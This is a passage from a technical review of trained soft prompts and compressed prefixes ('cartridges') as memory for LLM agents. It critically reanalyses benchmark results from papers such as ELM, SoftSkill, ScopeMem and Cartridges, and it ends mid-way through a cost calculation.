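In *Continual Self-Improvement with Lightweight Experiential Latent Memories*, Dorovatas, Kalaj and Aljundi (2026) store experience only in learned prompts. Their system, ELM, trains a separate soft prompt of 20 vectors for each maths problem the model is given, starting from embeddings from the question.

To train its prompts, ELM has the model write eight solutions to a problem and counts the most common final answer as correct. If five of the eight agree, those five get a reward of 1 and the others get 0, for an average of 0.625. Training makes each solution more or less likely depending on how far its reward is from the average, which is +0.375 for the five and −0.625 for the other three before any rescaling. ELM repeats this for ten training steps. This method doesn't need a supplied answer, but if most of the solutions share the same mistake,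 training reinforces that mistake.

For each new problem, ELM retrieves the stored prompt that best matches it, using either the model's input embeddings or the keys and queries inside its layers. The model answers once with the prompt and once without. If the answers differ, a verifier chooses between them. The verifier is a separate 7B model trained to score the steps of a mathematical solution.

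On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 45% to 51.4% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B's from 67% to 72.6%. Llama scored 46.3% when it was instead shown the most similar past problem and its solution as text. Dorovatas and colleagues conclude that a raw solution is too specific to help with other problems, and that training extracts something more general from it.

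The verifier complicates this comparison, because choosing the better of two answers helps even without memory. Dorovatas and colleagues measured that effect on two smaller sets of competition problems, AMC23 and AIME24. Scores are percentages, and the two ELM rows are for its two retrieval methods.

| Method | Llama, AMC23 | Llama, AIME24 | Qwen, AMC23 | Qwen, AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 20 | 3.3 | 50 | 10 |
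| Similar past solution as text | 21.7 | 3.3 | 38.3 | 12.2 |
| Two answers and the verifier, no memory | 25 | 4.2 | 57 | 16 |
| ELM, matching input embeddings | 26 | 6.7 | 56 | 12 |
| ELM, matching keys and queries | 23.3 | 7.8 | 62.5 | 13 |

Averaged over the four columns, the verifier without memory scores 25.6, and ELM scores 25.2 or 26.7. ELM's advantage over no memory mostly disappears when the method without memory also gets two answers and a verifier. These sets are small (AIME24 has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points), and a real effect of a few points could easily go undetected. MATH500 would give a more reliable answer, but the paper has no such control for it. The text-based methods also appear to have run without the verifier, so their scores don't show whether a learned prompt beats rereading under the same conditions.

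Dorovatas and colleagues tested single prompts without a verifier. They trained prompts on individual MATH500 problems, chose the best and ran it on the full set. Qwen's score rose from 67% to 73.4%, a large gain for 20 vectors trained on one problem, but Llama's stayed at 45%.

Llama's overall score did not change, but the prompt changed which problems it solved. Always choosing the correct answer when Llama got a problem right either with or without the prompt would give a score of 55.4%. This implies that the prompt repaired about 52 of the 500 problems and harmed about 52 others. For Qwen, the same calculation gives 53 repairs and 21 harms. On AMC23, harms made up 18.5% of all changes for Qwen's five best prompts and 21.6% for Llama's, or roughly one harm for every four repairs.

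Dorovatas and colleagues suspect that wrong majority answers are the cause. They couldn't find a simple statistic that predicts which problems will produce good prompts. Retrieval still returns some harmful ones, so ELM depends on the verifier to catch them. That works for maths, where the model can write two solutions and discard one. It would be harder for an agent whose actions delete files or change a database, unless the agent could try both solutions in a copy of the environment.

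### Turning a written skill into a prompt

An agent's experience may already exist as a skill document, a written guide to one kind of task. Tao, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *SoftSkill*, convert such a document into a soft prompt:

p = p₀ + Δp

Here p₀ is a table of the embeddings of the document's tokens, or only of its opening tokens, and Δp is the change that training adds. For question answering, the training data are correct answers. For agent tasks, they are successful trajectories by GPT-5.5, a stronger model, and training adjusts Δp so that the frozen model predicts what GPT-5.5 wrote.

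The best results come from question answering. A learned prompt of 32 vectors raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of hard maths questions from 22.4% to 64.5%, compared with 52.0% for an optimized skill document. However, the training answers contained no reasoning, and the model's responses were only about six tokens long, compared with an average of more than 4,400 with the document. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt may partly encode the expected form of an answer rather than a way to find it.

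Their results on agent tasks, with the larger Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, are less favourable:

| Task | No skill | Written skill | Learned prompt | Length of prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (searching office documents) | 25.6 | 26.7 | 33.8 | 32 vectors |
| ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) | 57.5 | 79.1 | 71.6 | same as the document |
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 39.6 | 52.5 | 28.2 | 8 vectors |

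Short prompts clearly succeeded on OfficeQA, where versions with 8 and 256 vectors scored 36.0% and 33.7%, also well above the written skill. On spreadsheets, every trained prompt did worse than no skill. On ALFWorld, prompts of 8 to 256 vectors scored between 57.5% and 62.7%, so they kept little of the document's benefit.

Training lowered the ALFWorld score from 79.1% to 71.6%. The prompt has as many vectors as the document has tokens, and before training it held only the document's own embeddings. Tao and colleagues made six such comparisons over the three tasks, and training lowered the test score in five of them.

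In a more controlled ALFWorld experiment with the 4B model, training raised the number of games won from 44 to 91 out of 134. The software made the model begin every reply with an action, so it couldn't reason first. When the model could write freely, it won about 89 games with the same document before any training. Training therefore seems to have made up for the restriction without adding much to what the agent could already do. It also saved no context, since the prompt was 2,806 vectors long.

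Even so, the learned prompt turned 48 losses into wins and only one win into a loss. In one game, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. The untrained agent kept examining the mug without picking it up until it ran out of its 50 steps, while the trained agent picked up the mug, switched on the lamp and won in three steps. In the game it newly lost, the trained agent had to put two CDs in a safe, but it kept searching the shelves and never looked in the drawers where the untrained agent had found a CD. The gains persisted when Tao and colleagues reworded the instructions, changed their formatting or added irrelevant text. In those tests, training turned 38 to 58 losses into wins and two to four wins into losses.

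### Training on the steps that matter

SoftSkill's poor spreadsheet results may come from imitating too much. A successful trajectory includes a few decisions that depend on the skill and a great deal of text that the model would have handled anyway. Jiang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Soft Skill Adaptation via Behavioral Localization in Tool-Using Agents*, look for the decisions that depend on it. They run the frozen model over each successful trajectory with and without the written skill, and compute for each token y:

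gain = ln( probability of y with the skill ) − ln( probability of y without it )

If the skill raises the probability of the right token from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain in log-probability is 1.39, compared with 0.01 for a rise from 0.95 to 0.96. Jiang and Wang multiply this gain by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric variant of KL divergence), which measures how much the whole distribution shifted, and select the tokens with the highest scores. The top 10% of tokens accounted for 96% of the total positive gain.

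They then train a prompt of 8 vectors. At the selected tokens, the training target is the model's prediction with the written skill in its context. At all other tokens, the target is its prediction without the skill, which discourages unintended changes.

The agent solved 97 of 280 spreadsheet tasks with no skill and 118 with the written skill. With one learned prompt for all the tasks, it solved 103, retaining 6 of the skill's 21 extra successes, or 29%. On-policy context distillation, which trains on the student's own attempts, retained 10. With SoftSkill's method, the agent solved 85. Choosing the right tokens to imitate removed the damage that full imitation had caused.

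Jiang and Wang draw more attention to a test in which each task had its own prompt. Their method solved 35 of 61 tasks, compared with 32 for the written skill. But they also had 61 successful trajectories for training, so they probably tested each prompt on the task it came from. If so, the result shows that eight vectors can help an agent repeat a known solution, which is much easier than helping it find a new one. The method solved only 28 tasks when 5% of the tokens were selected, so the result also depends a good deal on how many tokens are selected.

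Zhang and colleagues' soft prompts kept far more of their teacher's improvement than SoftSkill's did. Their teacher was a retrained copy of the student, so its answers probably contained fewer patterns unusual for the student than GPT-5.5's did. Their prompts were also much longer, but making SoftSkill's spreadsheet prompts longer didn't help much (30.0% at 256 vectors). The choice of teacher is therefore the more likely explanation, but nobody has tested it directly.

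### Models and tasks still untested

The original papers on EvoSC and ELM trained prompts only for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Yu and colleagues leave models with 70 billion or more to future work. Lai and colleagues ran EvoSC on other models, including Qwen 2.5 14B, but probably without its learned prompt. The largest model used with SoftSkill and with Jiang and Wang's method is Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token. None of the four original papers trains a prompt for a leading closed model, and doing so would require the developer's cooperation.

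Learned prompts also don't transfer reliably between models. Tao and colleagues converted prompts from the 4B model for use in the 35B one without further training. On questions about document images, the larger model scored 93.0% with the converted prompt and 87.6% without it. On the maths questions, it scored 15.3% with the converted prompt, about half of the 31.2% it scored without one. A developer who switches models may therefore have to retrain the prompts.

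The tasks are short by current standards. EvoSC's agents had at most fifteen rounds, agents in ALFWorld had fifty steps, and ELM's problems involved no tools. None of the four papers tests agents on software repair tasks that fill tens of thousands of tokens, although replacing text with vectors would save the most on long trajectories.

Larger models may also have less to gain. When Llama 3.1 70B reread 64 past successes on database tasks, its success rate rose from 81% to 90%, a far smaller gain than the 8B model's. If rereading barely helps a model, EvoSC's teacher has little improvement to distill into the prompt.

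## Does a learned prompt hold the experience, or only change how the model acts?

A learned prompt can raise an agent's score without holding anything specific from the agent's past. Suppose a developer trains a prompt on five hundred database trajectories, and the agent then makes fewer mistakes. The prompt may hold facts from those trajectories, such as which table lists the bookings. Or it may only make the agent look at a table before changing it, a habit that suits almost any database and that training on another agent's trajectories could have produced just as well. The success rate can be the same in both cases. The difference matters if the developer plans to delete the transcripts after training, because any facts the prompt doesn't hold will be lost.

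### Gains from vectors that hold nothing

Even untrained vectors can change a model's score. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports tests with random vectors drawn to match the average and spread of the model's own word embeddings. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 34.4% of the MATH500 problems in a chat format unfamiliar from its training, and 61.6% with random vectors in front of the input. The paper attributes the gain to the attention these vectors attract at the start of the answer, which makes the first few words less predictable and leads the model down different lines of reasoning. But with random vectors, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell from 85.8% to 76.3%.

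Another experiment replaced the vectors in three trained soft prompts with random ones, and accuracy hardly changed. The paper concludes that the gains from such prompts come mainly from inserting vectors, whatever they contain. But the model scored between 72.3% and 74.1% on MATH500 with the trained prompts and 73.0% with no prompt. Since the trained prompts produced no clear gain, replacing their contents can't show whether a helpful prompt's contents matter.

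Random vectors are still a useful control. Dorovatas and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 6.4 points with a prompt trained on a single problem. Random vectors placed after the question raised the same model's score by 17.2 points when the chat format was wrong, so part of the 6.4-point gain could have a similar cause.

*Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports a related result for models that reason about images using slots of vectors, which are supposed to act as a visual memory. Filling the slots with zeros, noise or a fixed vector changed accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points. Changing the markers around the slots had a large effect.

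### An encoder that never sees the history

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeMem*, ran a more direct test on an agent that operates a phone using Qwen3-VL-8B, a frozen model that can read screenshots. Before each action, the model receives the task, a running summary of the last three steps and the latest three screenshots. An encoder, which is a small trained network, produces sixteen new vectors at every step, and these go in front of the rest of the input at the input layer. Training adjusts only the encoder, using cross-entropy on the dataset's reference action for each step. EvoSC, in contrast, keeps its vectors fixed until its next training run.

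One encoder reads only the task, while another also reads the running summary and recent actions. If the vectors helped mainly by carrying history, the task-only encoder should have lost most of the gain, but it did about as well as the history encoder. On 1,463 test steps, the plain agent chose correctly 60.1% of the time. The task-only encoder added 12.0 percentage points and the history encoder added 11.8, a difference of three steps. Allowing for sampling error, reading the history improved accuracy by at most about 1.6 points.

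However, the agent already had the recent history in its context, so a second copy in the vectors could add little. The experiment can't show how the vectors would affect an agent that no longer had that history. It also covers only the last few steps of the current attempt, whereas consolidation is meant to preserve what an agent learned from hundreds of finished attempts.

In one sense, both encoders did store experience. They learned from their training trajectories how to choose better actions when operating a phone, which added about 12 points. They could apply this without a record of any particular attempt, which would be enough for many agents.

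### Repairs and harms

Because the vectors mostly changed decisions, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues counted repairs (wrong decisions that became right) and harms (right decisions that became wrong). With R repairs and H harms over N steps:

change in accuracy = (R − H) / N

They also tested a fixed-query prefix, a common design in which the same trained queries extract information from the agent's context at every step. It repaired 196 of the plain agent's wrong decisions but broke 115 of its 879 correct ones, or 13.1%. Accuracy therefore rose by (196 − 115) / 1,463 = 5.5 points, from 60.1% to 65.6%. The accuracy figures alone don't show that any correct decisions were lost.

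Harms are more serious for an agent than for a model that answers separate questions, because one wrong action can make a whole attempt fail. Suppose the plain agent would get all 14 steps of a task right, and each step has an independent 13.1% chance of harm. The agent would then get all 14 steps right only 0.869¹⁴ ≈ 14% of the time. This somewhat overstates the danger, because an agent can recover from some mistakes and the benchmark may count a valid alternative as wrong.

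The training objective explains part of the problem. Cross-entropy rewards the encoder for moving the agent toward the reference action at every step, and it has no separate term for leaving correct actions unchanged. The task-only encoder altered 72% of the agent's correct actions. Most of these changes were harmless, such as a tap in a slightly different place, but about one in nine made the action wrong.

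The agent's confidence is a poor guide to when to use the vectors. It helps detect the agent's errors, scoring 0.72 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but it scored only 0.53 at distinguishing the cases that the final ScopeMem system repaired from those it harmed.

### Leaving correct decisions alone

ScopeMem has the agent decide twice. The agent first answers without any vectors. The encoder then reads that answer and the agent's confidence in it, along with the task and recent history, and produces vectors for a second attempt at the same decision. The agent carries out the second answer. Training minimizes

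loss = cross-entropy + k · w · (divergence from the agent's original probabilities)

where k is 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong, and w grows with the agent's confidence. The penalty discourages changes to decisions that were already correct. The encoder never receives k, so it must learn to judge from the first answer and the context whether a change is needed.

| What the encoder reads | Training | Repairs | Harms | Gain (points) |
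|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Cross-entropy | 246 | 71 | 12.0 |
| Task and history | Cross-entropy | 240 | 68 | 11.8 |
| Task, history and first answer | Cross-entropy | 243 | 67 | 12.0 |
| Task, history and first answer | Penalty at every step | 212 | 47 | 11.3 |
| Task, history and first answer | Penalty only where the first answer was right (ScopeMem) | 254 | 49 | 14.0 |

Showing the encoder the first answer made almost no difference until the penalty was added. Applying the penalty at every step also preserved the agent's mistakes, resulting in 42 fewer repairs than ScopeMem. Two more training runs of ScopeMem gave similar results, with 250 repairs and 47 harms in one and 263 repairs and 52 harms in the other.

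ScopeMem broke 5.6% of the correct decisions. In the 14-step example, that rate would leave every decision intact about 45% of the time, up from 14%. ScopeMem calls the model twice at each step, which roughly doubles the delay.

ScopeMem seems to depend little on history. Giving the encoder a first answer from a different step lowered the gain by 1.6 points. An encoder trained without history lost 0.9 points, which is within sampling error.

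### What would count as stored experience

The clearest evidence that a learned prompt holds the experience would be the agent recalling particular facts from the transcripts without access to them, such as an unusual table name it couldn't guess. The benefit should also shrink if the prompt is replaced by one trained on a different history, with the same prompt length, starting values and amount of training. The agent should be able to use what it learned in tasks it hasn't seen, too. Success on new tasks is weak evidence by itself, because a general habit can also carry over to them. But a prompt that works only on its training tasks may just hold the solutions to those tasks.

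In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four agent systems that keep their experience as text. Replacing past trajectories with unrelated ones sharply lowered performance on most tasks, but replacing condensed lessons with unrelated ones usually changed little. In ReasoningBank, which keeps only condensed lessons, removing the lessons lowered success on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with irrelevant advice or meaningless symbols made little difference. An agent can therefore do better with a lesson in its context without using what the lesson says. EvoSC's ablation removed its lessons and learned prompt but didn't swap their contents, so it can't rule this out for either.

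One case in the ScopeMem paper does look like recall. The agent was using Mem-W, a rival system whose vectors encode retrieved past trajectories, and had to find the nearest open pharmacy in a map app and send its address to Alice in Messages. It correctly picked the second item in a list, where the nearest pharmacy had been in the retrieved trajectory. Two steps later it picked the first sharing option, which had been Messages in the old trajectory but was now WhatsApp. Although this is only one example, the mistake is better evidence of storage than the success, because a general habit of using phones well wouldn't lead the agent to choose the old position.

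*Memorilla* (2026) tests memory in text-based games, where an agent explores rooms and has 50 turns to reach a goal. The system stores each turn as text, and a trained module later converts the stored text into a few vectors suited to the current situation. The agent won 37.5% of new games in at least one of three attempts, compared with 25.0% when it had its full history as text. Specific memories should help here, since the agent needs to know which rooms it has visited. But the module could also have learned a general way to get the agent out of loops. Giving the module stored turns from a different game would help separate the two explanations.

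### How much text one vector can reproduce

A few vectors have the capacity to store a good deal of specific experience. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, put one trainable vector in front of a text and adjusted the vector until a frozen model could predict the text. Llama 3.1 8B reproduced 1,568 tokens of a book this way with at least 99% accuracy.

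For randomly chosen words, the limit was 792 tokens. A model can guess much of an ordinary sentence but almost nothing of a random sequence, so the vector has to supply nearly all of the random text. One vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty for books and 4,500 for random words. The vector consists of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits, so the model could use about 7% of that space. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and sixteen of them held 7,168 tokens for the much smaller Llama 3.2 1B. In *Exploring the Hidden Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025) got frozen models to produce many correct tokens in a single pass instead of one at a time.

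*Progressive Cramming* (Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues, 2026) found a serious weakness in the 99% standard, which measures each prediction with the correct earlier tokens in view. When the model had to continue from its own output, a mistake in the first or second token usually ruined the rest. For 1,568 tokens, average accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40%. The paper therefore used a stricter standard, lengthening the text one token at a time until the model could no longer reproduce it perfectly. By this standard, one vector held an average of 1,438 tokens, or 1,697 with an improved training method.

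If capacity kept growing in proportion to the number of vectors, EvoSC's 20 vectors could hold about 28,800 tokens. That is more than twice the 12,600 tokens of the twelve database trajectories they appear to replace, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the prompt's small effect.

However, a model that can recite a text from a vector can't necessarily use the information in it. Tarasov and colleagues placed each vector before the text it encoded and tested how well Llama 3.1 8B chose the most plausible continuation. Accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%, even though the model could still read the original text. On an exam that required written answers, the model gave no valid answers with such a vector, while a random vector did little damage. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored normal accuracy on the continuation test but progressively destroyed the model's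 ability to recite the text. Training had produced a strong signal for reciting the text that interfered with other tasks.

*NextMem* (2026) makes accurate reconstruction a goal for agent memory and distinguishes memory for facts from memory for carrying out tasks. That distinction is sensible, but an agent also has to answer questions from its factual memory, which is harder than reciting it.

### One vector in place of a system prompt

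A vector becomes more useful when it is also trained to make the model act on the text it replaces. In *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs*, Dong, Jia and colleagues (2026) compressed system prompts, the standing instructions that developers put before a conversation. They first trained a helper vector that makes the model repeat whatever text comes before it. They then trained the replacement vector toward two goals. One was to make the model reproduce the system prompt when the helper follows the replacement vector. The other, which received 90% of the weight, was context distillation, which trains the vector to make the model respond as it would with the full system prompt.

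The table shows scores for Llama 3.1 8B. The role-play score is the percentage of answers that a judge model preferred to a reference answer, and the maths score is accuracy on GSM8K.

| What comes before the question | Role-play | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 73.7 |
| Full system prompt | 69.3 | 82.0 |
| One vector, both goals | 66.2 | 81.7 |
| One vector, reproduction only | 21.4 | 2.5 |
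| One vector, trained on labelled answers | 46.7 | 74.2 |
| Sixteen vectors, trained on labelled answers | 28.5 | 73.6 |

Dong and colleagues report that their vector keeps about 98% of the full prompt's performance, but that figure includes what the model can do with no prompt. The share of the prompt's improvement that the vector keeps is (66.17 − 60.37) / (69.29 − 60.37) = 65% for role-play and 97% for maths. Across four models and both tasks, this share ranges from 62% to 106%, which is still impressive for one vector replacing prompts of roughly 340 and 1,580 tokens.

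The maths prompt consists of worked examples, so much of what the vector has to encode is how to lay out an answer. The role-play prompts also contain specific rules, such as never admitting to being an AI, and in a published example the model followed that rule with only the vector in place of the prompt. Neither score separately measures whether the model can recall particular facts from the prompt.

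Results depend heavily on the training method. When Dong and colleagues combined distillation with reproduction but left out the helper, five runs with Llama 3.2 1B gave maths scores between 7.0% and 41.1%. With the helper, all five scores were between 42.7% and 43.1%.

### One vector for each procedure

In *TokMem*, Wu, Hao and Mou (2025) give each procedure its own vector. The model reads a question, picks the vector for the matching procedure, and answers with that vector in its context. They trained one vector for each of a thousand language tasks, using 500 examples per task. Llama 3.1 8B, with its own weights frozen, picked the right vector 97.5% of the time. Its answers scored 64.8 on a measure of text overlap, compared with 29.5 without memory and 42.6 when a search system supplied examples as text.

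One general habit is unlikely to work for a thousand tasks, so these vectors probably hold something specific to each. But they hold a procedure, and the tests, which use new examples of familiar tasks, don't show whether the model could recall any single training example.

Wu and colleagues also overloaded their vectors to see how memory degrades. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, so a perfect score is 1. With one vector, perplexity rose from 3.3 for 1,024 tokens of fan fiction to 12.3 for 4,096. With five vectors, it rose only from 1.03 to 1.9.

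Combining procedures was harder for the frozen model. On questions that needed two to four tool calls, Llama 3.1 8B scored 82.8 out of 100 for choosing the right tools and 62.8 for giving them the right inputs. After Wu and colleagues briefly trained the model's weights on a different set of tools, the scores rose to 99.1 and 89.3. Most agent tasks require combining procedures, so vectors in front of a completely frozen model may not be enough for them.

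The position of the vectors also matters. TokMem puts them after the question, whereas a learned prompt normally comes before it. Wu and colleagues compared the two positions on GSM8K with Llama 3.2 1B. When they trained on a fifth of the data, none of the model's answers followed the required format with the vectors before the question, while with the vectors after it, 98.0% did and 37.7% were correct. When they trained on all the data, moving the vectors from before the question to after it raised the share of answers in the required format from 82.8% to 97.4%, and accuracy from 30.0% to 39.1%. An agent with only a few dozen past attempts to learn from is closer to the case with less training data.

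## How much history can be compressed, and when is that cheaper than rereading it?

A model that can recite a text from one vector often can't use the information in the text. In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu and colleagues tried to compress texts and still get usable answers, and their work is still the fullest test of a trained prefix. They call each prefix a cartridge and designed it for long texts that many people ask about, such as a patient's records or a company's annual report. Training a prefix takes a lot of computing resources, but the developer does it only once per text, and every later question then needs fewer resources.

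### Why reciting a document isn't enough

When Eyuboglu and colleagues trained prefixes to predict the text of companies' annual reports, the model could recite a report using 107 times less memory than the ordinary cache, but it answered other questions poorly because the training loss only measures how well the model continues the report. The loss doesn't depend on how the model would respond to requests whose answers aren't in the report, such as a calculation from its figures or, in one of the paper's examples, a poem based on them. A prefix can also lower its loss by pushing the model to continue the report whatever the user has typed. Tarasov and colleagues found that kind of interference with single vectors.

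Eyuboglu and colleagues' remedy, self-study, trains on conversations about the document instead of the document itself:

1. The software cuts the document into chunks of 512 to 4,096 tokens and puts one chunk in the model's context.
2. It adds a generic instruction, such as a request to open a conversation with a question about the text. The model writes a user's message in response.
3. The same model, with the chunk still in view but without that instruction, answers the message.
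4. Training applies context distillation to the conversation, with the model that has the chunk in context as teacher and the model with only the prefix as student.

The student has no chunk in its context, and the same prefix must work for conversations about every chunk. The generic instructions come in five types, including requests for summaries, practical uses and creative writing. Using all five instead of one raised the score for translating Kalamang from 24.1 to 32.0 and accuracy on LongHealth, a set of questions about fictional patient records, from 43.6% to 48.4%. It made no clear difference on QASPER, whose questions about research papers need less reasoning.

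The starting values matter even more, and prefixes initialized from the document's own opening did best. Some of their final score doesn't come from training, though, because they already contain part of the document. *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory* (Shepard, 2026) measured the two contributions separately, using Llama 3.1 8B and single patient records. The model scored 41.5% with no record, 48.7% with the untrained prefix and 59.2% with the prefix trained by self-study. Of 1,000 answers, training corrected 195 that had been wrong and made 90 wrong that had been right.

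### How far a text will shrink

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested texts of 100,000 to 484,000 tokens. Averaged over their benchmarks, the prefixes matched the model's results with the text in context while using 38.6 times less memory and raising peak throughput 26.4-fold. The memory reduction varied widely, from up to 10-fold on LongHealth to up to 100-fold on QASPER. The QASPER result is weaker evidence because its score measures the probability the model assigns to the reference answers, not whether the model's own answers are right. Methods that need less computation, such as summarizing the text or dropping part of the cache, lost quality even when they reduced memory only 2-fold.

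The longest text was a Kalamang textbook of 484,000 tokens, almost four times the context window of the Llama 8B model used. Self-study could still cover the whole book because it processes one chunk at a time. The prefix beat the same model given the first 130,000 tokens by up to 11.0 points, and it matched the model given a 60,000-token version that people had cut down to the useful parts. A million-token window would now hold the whole textbook, so this advantage matters mainly for small models and for much longer histories.

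The number of gigabytes saved depends on the model. In Stanford HAI's *Offline Studying Shrinks the Cost of Contextually Aware AI*, Eyuboglu says a 70,000-word legal document might fill more than 100 GB as a cache, compared with 400 KB as plain text. Llama 3.1 8B, at 128 KiB per token, would need about 12 GB for the same document.

"Matching the full text" is also easier than it sounds, because models read very long inputs badly. Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert (2026) measured this in *Cartridges at Scale*, using Qwen3-8B on LongHealth. The model answered 87.4% of questions correctly when it read only the relevant patient's record, but 65.5% when it read ten patients' records together. They gave every document its own prefix and compared the results with the harder standard, reading the relevant document alone. Scores are percentages, and each prefix column gives the ratio of the document's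 length to the prefix's.

| Text | No document | Whole document | Prefix, 2× | Prefix, 10× | Prefix, 100× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient records (LongHealth) | 37.5 | 87.4 | 81.1 | 80.1 | 77.3 |
| Stories and articles (QuALITY) | 43.6 | 82.5 | 78.6 | 77.6 | 76.4 |
| IT support notes (TechQA) | 21.1 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 75.2 | 74.7 |
| Earnings reports with tables (FinQA) | 2.9 | 66.8 | 62.7 | 50.7 | 23.0 |

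The support notes can be compressed 100× without loss. Scores on the patient records drop about six points with any compression, then fall little further as it increases. The earnings reports are the hardest to compress because questions about them usually need exact figures from a table. At 100×, the prefix keeps less than a third of the benefit of having the document. Agent trajectories contain plenty of similar material, such as query results, file listings and identifiers. A very short prefix may be enough for an agent that only needs the habits in its history, but probably not for one that needs these exact values.

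Shepard's results are worse than either paper's. With the self-study recipe unchanged, prefixes of the main size scored 23.0 to 29.5 points below reading the patient's record. The best size came within 11.4 points but compressed the record only 1.3-fold. Better training data may explain part of the difference. Hardalov and colleagues had a larger model write the questions, twenty at a time, with more questions from longer documents. These changes raised accuracy from 55.9% to 64.7% on a ten-document test with FinQA.

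### Putting separate prefixes together

An agent's history arrives in pieces, so it would be convenient to train a prefix for each piece and load only the ones a task needs. Eyuboglu and colleagues tried this with the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, each around 100,000 tokens long. They trained one prefix per report, joined two of them end to end, and asked questions that required information from both reports. The model assigned the correct answers a higher probability than it did with only one prefix, or with the text of both reports cut to fit its context window. The second comparison was easy to beat, because the cut removed more than a third of the text.

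Loading prefixes in pairs turned out to be a lenient test. When Hardalov and colleagues trained twenty patients' prefixes separately, the model scored 73.6% with only the relevant patient's prefix loaded and 26.0% with all twenty, which was worse than the 37.5% it scored with no record at all. They then trained the prefixes together, adding other patients' prefixes as distractors in a quarter of the examples. This raised accuracy with all twenty loaded to 77.8%, and shuffling their order had no effect.

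Shepard tested numbers of prefixes between two and twenty. Joining two lost 3.8 points, which could be chance, joining four lost 16.9, and joining eight lost 26.3. About half of the loss with eight came from duplicate start-of-text markers. A normal Llama input contains one such marker, which attracts a lot of attention, but each prefix brought its own copy. Removing the seven extra copies reduced the loss to 12.5 points. Shepard also tried a form of joint training, but the loss with eight was still 22.5 points. In that version, 30% of each prefix's training conversations came from other patients' records, but the other prefixes don't seem to have been loaded during training. Hardalov and colleagues did load them, which may be why their version worked.

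One large prefix for the whole collection avoids the problem of joining separate ones, but it did worse. On LongHealth, a shared prefix of 28,672 positions scored 72.6%, compared with 80.1% for separate prefixes that were slightly smaller in total. The separate prefixes had an unfair advantage, because the software loaded the right one for each question, whereas a real system would have to choose. Hardalov and colleagues used an ordinary text search to find relevant passages, then loaded the prefixes of the documents those passages came from. On LongHealth this scored 76.5% with 566 positions, compared with 75.4% for pasting in 9,860 tokens of passages. Pasted text did slightly better on the support notes (73.2% against 71.0%) and also did better on the earnings reports.

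### When the question has nothing to do with the history

Loading the wrong prefix can do harm as well as waste memory. In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) loaded a prefix for one document and asked unrelated questions. The models lost general knowledge, followed instructions less well, and more often claimed that the document contained an answer when it didn't. All of these effects were larger than with the full document in context. A model can mostly ignore irrelevant text, but self-study never trains the prefix on questions where it should have no effect. Eyuboglu and colleagues had seen little sign of this harm. In their tests, accuracy on a general knowledge exam fell only from 54.7% to 54.3% as the prefix grew, but that comparison doesn't include a model without a prefix.

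Laguna and colleagues tried two remedies. One mixes general conversations into self-study, with the plain model as teacher, much as Jiang and Wang did for the tokens that didn't depend on a skill. Making these conversations 1% of the mix helped considerably, and 5% removed much of the damage with little loss on questions about the document. The other is a router that compares each question with the ten most similar training questions and unloads the prefix if the match is poor. It kept the prefix for over 90% of relevant questions and unloaded it for over 90% of unrelated ones. An agent starting a task unlike anything in its history needs one of these safeguards.

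### Documents and trajectories

All of these experiments compressed documents, and no published work appears to have used self-study on an agent's trajectories. The closest recent papers shorten the cache without training a prefix. *StepKV* (2026) keeps the entries of an agent's cache that later steps depend on most. *KV-streams for Efficient Compaction in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discards entries while the agent trains, which made training 3.7 to 11.3 times faster on one set of text games and 1.2 to 3.1 times faster on ALFWorld's household tasks. That training also updated the model's own weights, so the model could adapt to the missing entries.

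Eyuboglu, who helped invent cartridges, co-founded Engram, a company that trains models on a customer's information and sells access to them for use by agents. According to AI Engineer's *Enterprise AI memory and agent infrastructure*, Engram's work with the legal AI company Harvey combines knowledge in a model's parameters with written notes and document search.

Self-study would need changes to suit trajectories. Its instructions produce questions about a text, but an agent has to choose actions in new situations, so the training conversations would have to be about those choices. Chunking is a bigger problem. A chunk of 4,096 tokens holds three whole database trajectories from LifelongAgentBench, or one from its knowledge graph tasks, so the teacher would miss any pattern that only shows up across twenty attempts, such as a command that usually works but fails on one kind of table. EvoSC's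 teacher reads up to twenty trajectories at once, which takes more compute but makes such patterns visible. But twenty attempts at similar tasks repeat each other far more than twenty patients' records do, so they might compress better.

### How many queries repay the training

Eyuboglu and colleagues needed about 30 minutes on eight H100 chips to train a prefix for Llama 8B that was as good as the full text. That is 30 × 60 × 8 = 14,400 GPU-seconds. If a query with the full history costs c GPU-seconds and the prefix makes it s times cheaper, the number of queries that repays the training is

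N = 14,400 / (c − c/s)

Nobody has published c for this case, so take 5 GPU-seconds as an assumption. It is at least the right order of magnitude, since Zweiger, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching*, timed a 12-billion-parameter model at 7 seconds for one pass over 60,000 tokens on a single H200. Using the 26.4-fold gain in throughput for s:

N = 14,400 / (5 − 0.19) ≈ 3,000 queries

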